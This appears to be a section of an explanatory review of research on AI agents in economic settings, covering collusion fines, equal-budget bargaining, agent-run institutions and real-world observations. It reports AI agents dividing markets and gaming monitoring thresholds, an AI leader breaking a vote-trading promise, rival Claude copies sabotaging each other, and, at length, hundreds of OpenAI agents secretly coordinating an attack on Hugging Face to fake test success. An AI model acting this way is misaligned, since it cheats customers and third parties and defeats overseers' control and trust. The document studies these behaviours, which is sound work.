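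In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a Cournot market with two firms and two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. With the same demand as before, firms acting independently would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices would be about 63, and each firm would earn 1,444 a round. If the firms divided the market, with each making only 60 units of its cheaper product, both prices would be 70 and each firm would earn 1,800 a round, 356 more than before.

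A monitoring program looked for signs of such a division, such as one firm dominating a product or a firm specialising heavily. Fines were 35% of a round's profit at first, then 75% and 100% for repeated violations. A fine deters a violation if the fine times the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain. The first fine would be 35% of a profit of 1,800, or 630, so the program would have to catch the firms at least 56% of the time, compared with 20% when the fine is 100% of profit.

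The researchers compared these rules with no rules at all and with a written ban on collusion that nobody enforced. They ran 90 markets under each arrangement, pairing GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash (all older models) with themselves or with each other. They scored each run from 0 (no sign of market division) to 4 (severe). A run scored 4 if, for example, a firm put more than about 84% of its output into one product, compared with 64% for independent firms.

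| | No rules | Written ban | Rules with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| **Runs with severe division** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect, and GPT-5 Mini pairs divided the market more with it than without it. Rules with fines lowered the score for all six combinations of models, including the mixed pairs. This is good evidence that penalties can change what language-model agents do when instructions don't. But the threat of a fine was rarely enough by itself. Firms received a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and the program imposed 427 fines.

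The benefit to customers is less clear. The program penalised the same signs that the researchers used to measure collusion, so a firm could improve its score by making a little more of its second product without lowering prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Specialisation can also be efficient when each firm has lower costs for a different product. If each firm can make up to 100 units and takes prices as given, each would make 100 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, and the price would be 50. The scoring would treat this perfectly competitive outcome as severe collusion. Profits fell, but the fines themselves accounted for some of the drop.

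### Equal budgets and separate markets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) addresses two problems that fines on sellers don't solve. Buyers could lose out because their agents negotiate poorly, and a market crash could hurt people who have never used an agent. The paper's example of a crash is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden fall in share prices. AI agents could also trade too fast for people to step in.

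A "sandbox economy" is the paper's term for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade. It may have its own currency, and limits on exchanging that currency for ordinary money would slow the spread of a crash. A completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to book real rooms and buy real electricity. No single company or government can set how open the market is. Each firm may gain by connecting its own agents more closely to the outside economy, while everyone shares the risk. Market operators and financial regulators would have to agree on how open the market should be and enforce that limit together.

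Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin to make bargaining fairer. Every user gets the same number of credits, which their agents use to bid for shared resources. The result is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and remaining credits to their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and want the same hotel room, which is worth 40 credits to Ana and 60 to Ben. If Ben takes the room and pays Ana 25, she has 125 credits, and he has the room and 75 credits. Ben's share is worth 115 to Ana and 135 to Ben, so neither would swap. Any payment from 20 to 30 passes this test. But if Ben's agent talks Ana's agent into accepting 5, Ana ends up with 105 credits and would much rather have Ben's share, which is worth 135 to her.

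Equal budgets don't make up for unequal agents, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. In Anthropic's marketplace, employees with a weaker model got worse terms. People without agents would also have nothing to bid for them, and if users could buy extra credits, the budgets would soon become unequal. An auction run by a neutral program would leave less room for persuasion than private haggling, but bidders could still collude.

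### Property rights inside one system

In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) applies the same economic ideas to the parts of a single AI system. Chai compares current training, in which people or models judge outputs and correct the bad ones, to a city that has no property rights and needs a policeman for every dispute. In Chai's alternative, separate modules for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation compete for computing power. Each module has its own budget, which grows if it performs well. If they shared one budget, it would be hard to tell which module had wasted it. Humans would decide which modules exist, set the terms of competition, and monitor the results.

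The scheme addresses waste inside the system better than harm to people outside it. If the exploration module finds a shortcut that helps the user by cheating a stranger, no module is penalized unless the designer arranges it. Chai would build such penalties into the competition, for example by letting the rules module put unchecked exploration at a disadvantage. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm and how large the penalty should be, which is the problem designers already face when they choose what to reward in training. Modules might also collude against their monitor, like the two agents competing for a bonus. Chai expects such a design to penalize misalignment and make it detectable and correctable, but not to eliminate it.

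### Agents that ignore prices

All these mechanisms rely on agents responding to changes in prices or penalties. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) found that agents often didn't respond to such changes. The study simulated a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents, which in most runs were built on the Chinese model Qwen3.8-27B. The agents worked, shopped and ran businesses, and owners could change prices and wages.

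When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices. In a textbook market, crowded restaurants would raise their prices and compete for staff, so workers would share in the gains. In another test, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Nearly two simulated weeks later, they still had about 97% of the money, whereas people typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

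Some of this comes from the simulation's design. Menus started with fixed prices, and agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the result. Replacing Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome they compared, so the findings may not hold for other models. Still, the agents were slow to learn from failure. They kept trying to start conversations after thousands of notices that they were already in too many, and a fine might have as little effect on agents like these.

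The pricing agents in the other experiments changed their prices readily, but setting prices was their only task. An agent with many other tasks may need explicit instructions to watch prices and penalties before a market can influence its behavior.

### Who enforces the rules

In the Cournot experiment, the enforcer was an ordinary program with fixed rules. Such a program can't be bribed, but it can only look for patterns that someone specified in advance. Deciding whether a private message contains a threat, or whether a price cut was a punishment, takes judgement. AI agents are obvious candidates for this work because they can read every message and act as fast as the market moves.

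*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI agent could have authority over others. Groups of six agents lived on a limited supply of energy and could earn more by solving three tasks a day. In a version without paid work, the agents talked and held elections but never gave each other energy. With paid work, they made gifts and loans and traded votes for access to tasks.

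In 12 of these simulations, the agents elected a leader. In six, the leader assigned the tasks. In the other six, the leader had no power and the system assigned them at random. Leaders with power gave themselves more of the work, and inequality in work and energy rose. But tasks also went unassigned on about 2.7 fewer days out of 25, and the longest time that any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter. An AI official may therefore do the job better than random assignment and still abuse the position. One candidate promised a task to another agent in return for its vote, won, and gave the tasks to others. It later admitted breaking the promise.

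Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes safeguards against such abuse. The paper sets out seven principles:

- Those who use a shared resource contribute to it.
- Authority is accountable and open to challenge.
- Different functions stay separate.
- Judgements are independent.
- Criticism leads to correction.
- Humans set the goals.
- The rules change as people learn what works.

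Törnberg's main example is a scientific journal for AI agents. Reviewing other papers earns credits, and submitting one uses them. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator would have to supply three for each paper it submits, which matches the reviewing work it creates. The credits could encourage careless reviews, so others would review the reviews. The journal would record editors' decisions and the reasons for them, and authors could appeal to someone independent.

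AI judges are hard to make independent of one another. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If all three are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, and their agreement makes the error look more convincing. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record their opinions before they see one another's. Like using outside supervisors, this would also make secret deals harder.

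Like Hadfield, Törnberg would hold the people or organisations that operate AI agents accountable for what those agents do. If an AI enforcer took bribes, its operator would be liable. This again depends on someone detecting the bribe, and on courts that the agents don't control.

Even honest AI enforcers would protect customers only if that were part of their job. In the two-product example, dividing the market brings the two firms an extra 711 a round and costs their customers 889. Agents voting on their own rules would have reason to punish theft and broken contracts, which hurt them, but both firms would vote to abolish the fine for dividing the market. A rule against cartels therefore has to come from someone who answers to the customers. Törnberg gives humans authority over the goals and acceptable risks of AI institutions, and wants that authority to be accountable to the people affected.

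## What has been observed among agents in real use

German motorists may already have paid more for fuel because there was no such rule. In 2017, software that sets prices automatically became widely available to Germany's petrol stations, which have rival owners. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

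Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly. Most changes came around the time the software went on sale. Because stations that chose to adopt it might have earned more anyway, the researchers used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

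In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% if both did. At a margin of 10 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add €1.40 to the price of 50 litres.

Stations without rivals didn't gain from the software, as they should have if it had simply been better at predicting demand. This suggests that it weakened competition, as pricing agents have done in the laboratory. But the researchers could see only prices, so they can't tell whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or had just stopped making them. They also know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm acted anticompetitively. The programs only set prices and were much simpler than today's AI agents, but the study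 is still the best evidence from a real market that programs working for rival owners can end up benefiting each other's owners at their customers' expense.

### A market among colleagues

The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal also worked for different people, though all of them were Claude models. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent then had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees then exchanged the goods their agents had traded in one of the all-Opus versions.

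People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku made for them. This matters because competition can drive out worse agents only if their users can tell that they are worse.

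How people told their agents to bargain mattered less. Some employees asked for hard bargaining, while others wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on selling prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less either. With only 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

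Project Deal is weak evidence on whether self-interest keeps agents honest. The agents only agreed on terms, and their users then met to swap the goods. The users were colleagues, so anyone who failed to turn up would have had to explain why to someone they worked with. Anthropic also notes that it did not make the market especially competitive, and that companies might use manipulation to win over other people's agents.

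### Cooperation without contract or payment

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Each had its own task and was meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main purpose of the attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked, so that the agents could make cheating look like success. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

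The attack gained the agents nothing because the scoring program never ran the check they were trying to fool, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

These agents soon developed rules of their own, although no contract or law required them to cooperate and nobody paid them to. They claimed particular jobs, asked one another to hold off, and announced plans so that others could veto them. Once, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not answer. Another agent announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and another complained that nobody had answered its requests to pause.

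After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys that others could use to check their signatures. Hadfield and Arbel want the law to give agents lasting identities, and these agents had begun to create their own so they could break the rules together more effectively. Chassang interprets the incident as natural selection among ideas that agents passed to one another, rather than among copies of the agents.

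Most agents shared what they found with no clear benefit to their own task, and explicit trades were very rare. METR did not notice any agents free-riding by reading everyone else's discoveries and contributing nothing, though a purely self-interested agent would have had reason to do so.

But the agents' interests did overlap. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. These agents had little chance of passing alone, and a general way to cheat would have helped them all. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. Of the 100, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, while 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

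Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been in contact with the group for at least four hours quickly joined in. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to do real harm, then continued when another agent wrote "GO". According to Katja Grace, law depends on a large group siding with victims, but in this case the large group sided with the attackers.

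The incident also weakens Matthew Barnett's argument that plotters risk being exposed by everyone they recruit. Hundreds of agents knew about the attack, but a security alert led OpenAI to discover it, more than a week after it began. However, the agents may have had no obvious way to report it.

OpenAI ran the test without many of its usual safeguards. It later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models can make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use would do this. The incident has still changed some minds. The economist Joshua Gans had argued for waiting for evidence of harm from AI before acting, but in *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) he writes that the evidence has arrived.

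### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some of the agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to end their own run or make them fail their own task. METR documents several cases, and i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) brought them to a wider audience in November.

One agent had a very large budget left and worried that stopping early would waste its chance. After others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A peer pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds. The agent that had promised decided to run the experiment, though METR is not certain that it did.

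One volunteer, the agent that first proposed one type of experiment, prepared an ambitious version but cancelled it minutes before the end of its run. It had estimated that the experiment would be useful in less than 5% of cases, with perhaps more than a 20% risk that the agent would fail its own task.

Many of the volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had almost run out, and some volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer too early. That alone does not explain why they volunteered. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing and would give it up to run an experiment that raises the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each, which means three more passes on average. An agent that cared only about its own result would refuse, but one that cared even 1% as much about each of the others as about itself would volunteer,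 because 0.01 × 3 is more than 0.02. A slight tendency to do as others ask could have the same effect.

An online essay, *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational*, argues that self-interest alone could explain the sacrifices. Suppose 100 agents each have a 5% chance of passing, and one of them could raise the chances of the other 99 to 20% by giving up its own. If they drew lots to choose that agent, each would have a 19.8% chance before the draw, so all of them would want to take part. But the agent that lost the draw would do better to back out and keep its 5%, which is the commitment problem again. As one reader pointed out, the real agents had no way to bind themselves and could expect no later rounds in which others might reward or punish them.

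The essay's author had assumed that training would reward agents for committing themselves in this way. Another reader objected that many common training methods favour agents that consider only the effects of their own actions. The author conceded that the sacrifices were "a bit mysterious".

Another possible explanation is that the agents shared a goal, so an agent may not have cared which copy passed. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might help the collective. But each agent's instructions gave it only its own task, so a shared goal must have come from something other than the instructions.

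Training is the most likely source. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work together on the same task, and believes that the unauthorised communication began when this behaviour carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. Another online essay, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, suggests that such training could also have taught agents to sacrifice themselves. Suppose five agents each receive a reward equal to the group's total number of correct answers. If they work separately and only one succeeds, each gets 1. If one gives up its own answer to find a clue that lets three others succeed, all five get 3. An agent trained this way might keep making sacrifices in a test that has no group reward.

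OpenAI rewarded agents as a group in earlier systems, including one that played the video game Dota 2, but it is a guess that it did so with this model. A reader of the essay proposed that the agents had instead learned to follow whatever instructions they found around them. If so, they should sacrifice themselves when others press them to, whereas group rewards should make them do it when they expect the group to benefit. METR's cases fit both explanations. Some early volunteers acted on their own initiative, and the agent that backed out weighed the benefits against the risks, but recruiters pressed other agents hard. According to i24NEWS, the sociologist Or Rubin says the models may also have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing.

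If training explains this cooperation, it can arise without any incentive, and penalties may do little to stop agents that have already accepted the end of their run.

### Copies and strangers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were built on only a few OpenAI models. *Liquid intelligence*, an essay about the incident, argues that copies have a strong reason to cooperate, because an agent that cooperates can expect its copy to do the same. But copies of Claude sabotaged one another in Anthropic's test with three conflicting software rewrites, which was based on behaviour the company had seen in real use.

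The difference may be due to whether one agent's success prevented another's. Only one version of the server software could be in use at a time, so each Claude agent's success meant failure for the other two. In OpenAI's test, any number of agents could pass. If only one of the 1,200 could have passed, an agent that shared its discoveries would have helped its rivals, and the agents might have cooperated much less.

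Agents from different developers might also have less regard for one another. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how much five models considered other AI systems' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for instances of their own model family than for other models. It is unclear whether such regard played any part in the Hugging Face incident. If it did, it would be a poor basis for peace between agents from rival developers and would give humans no protection.
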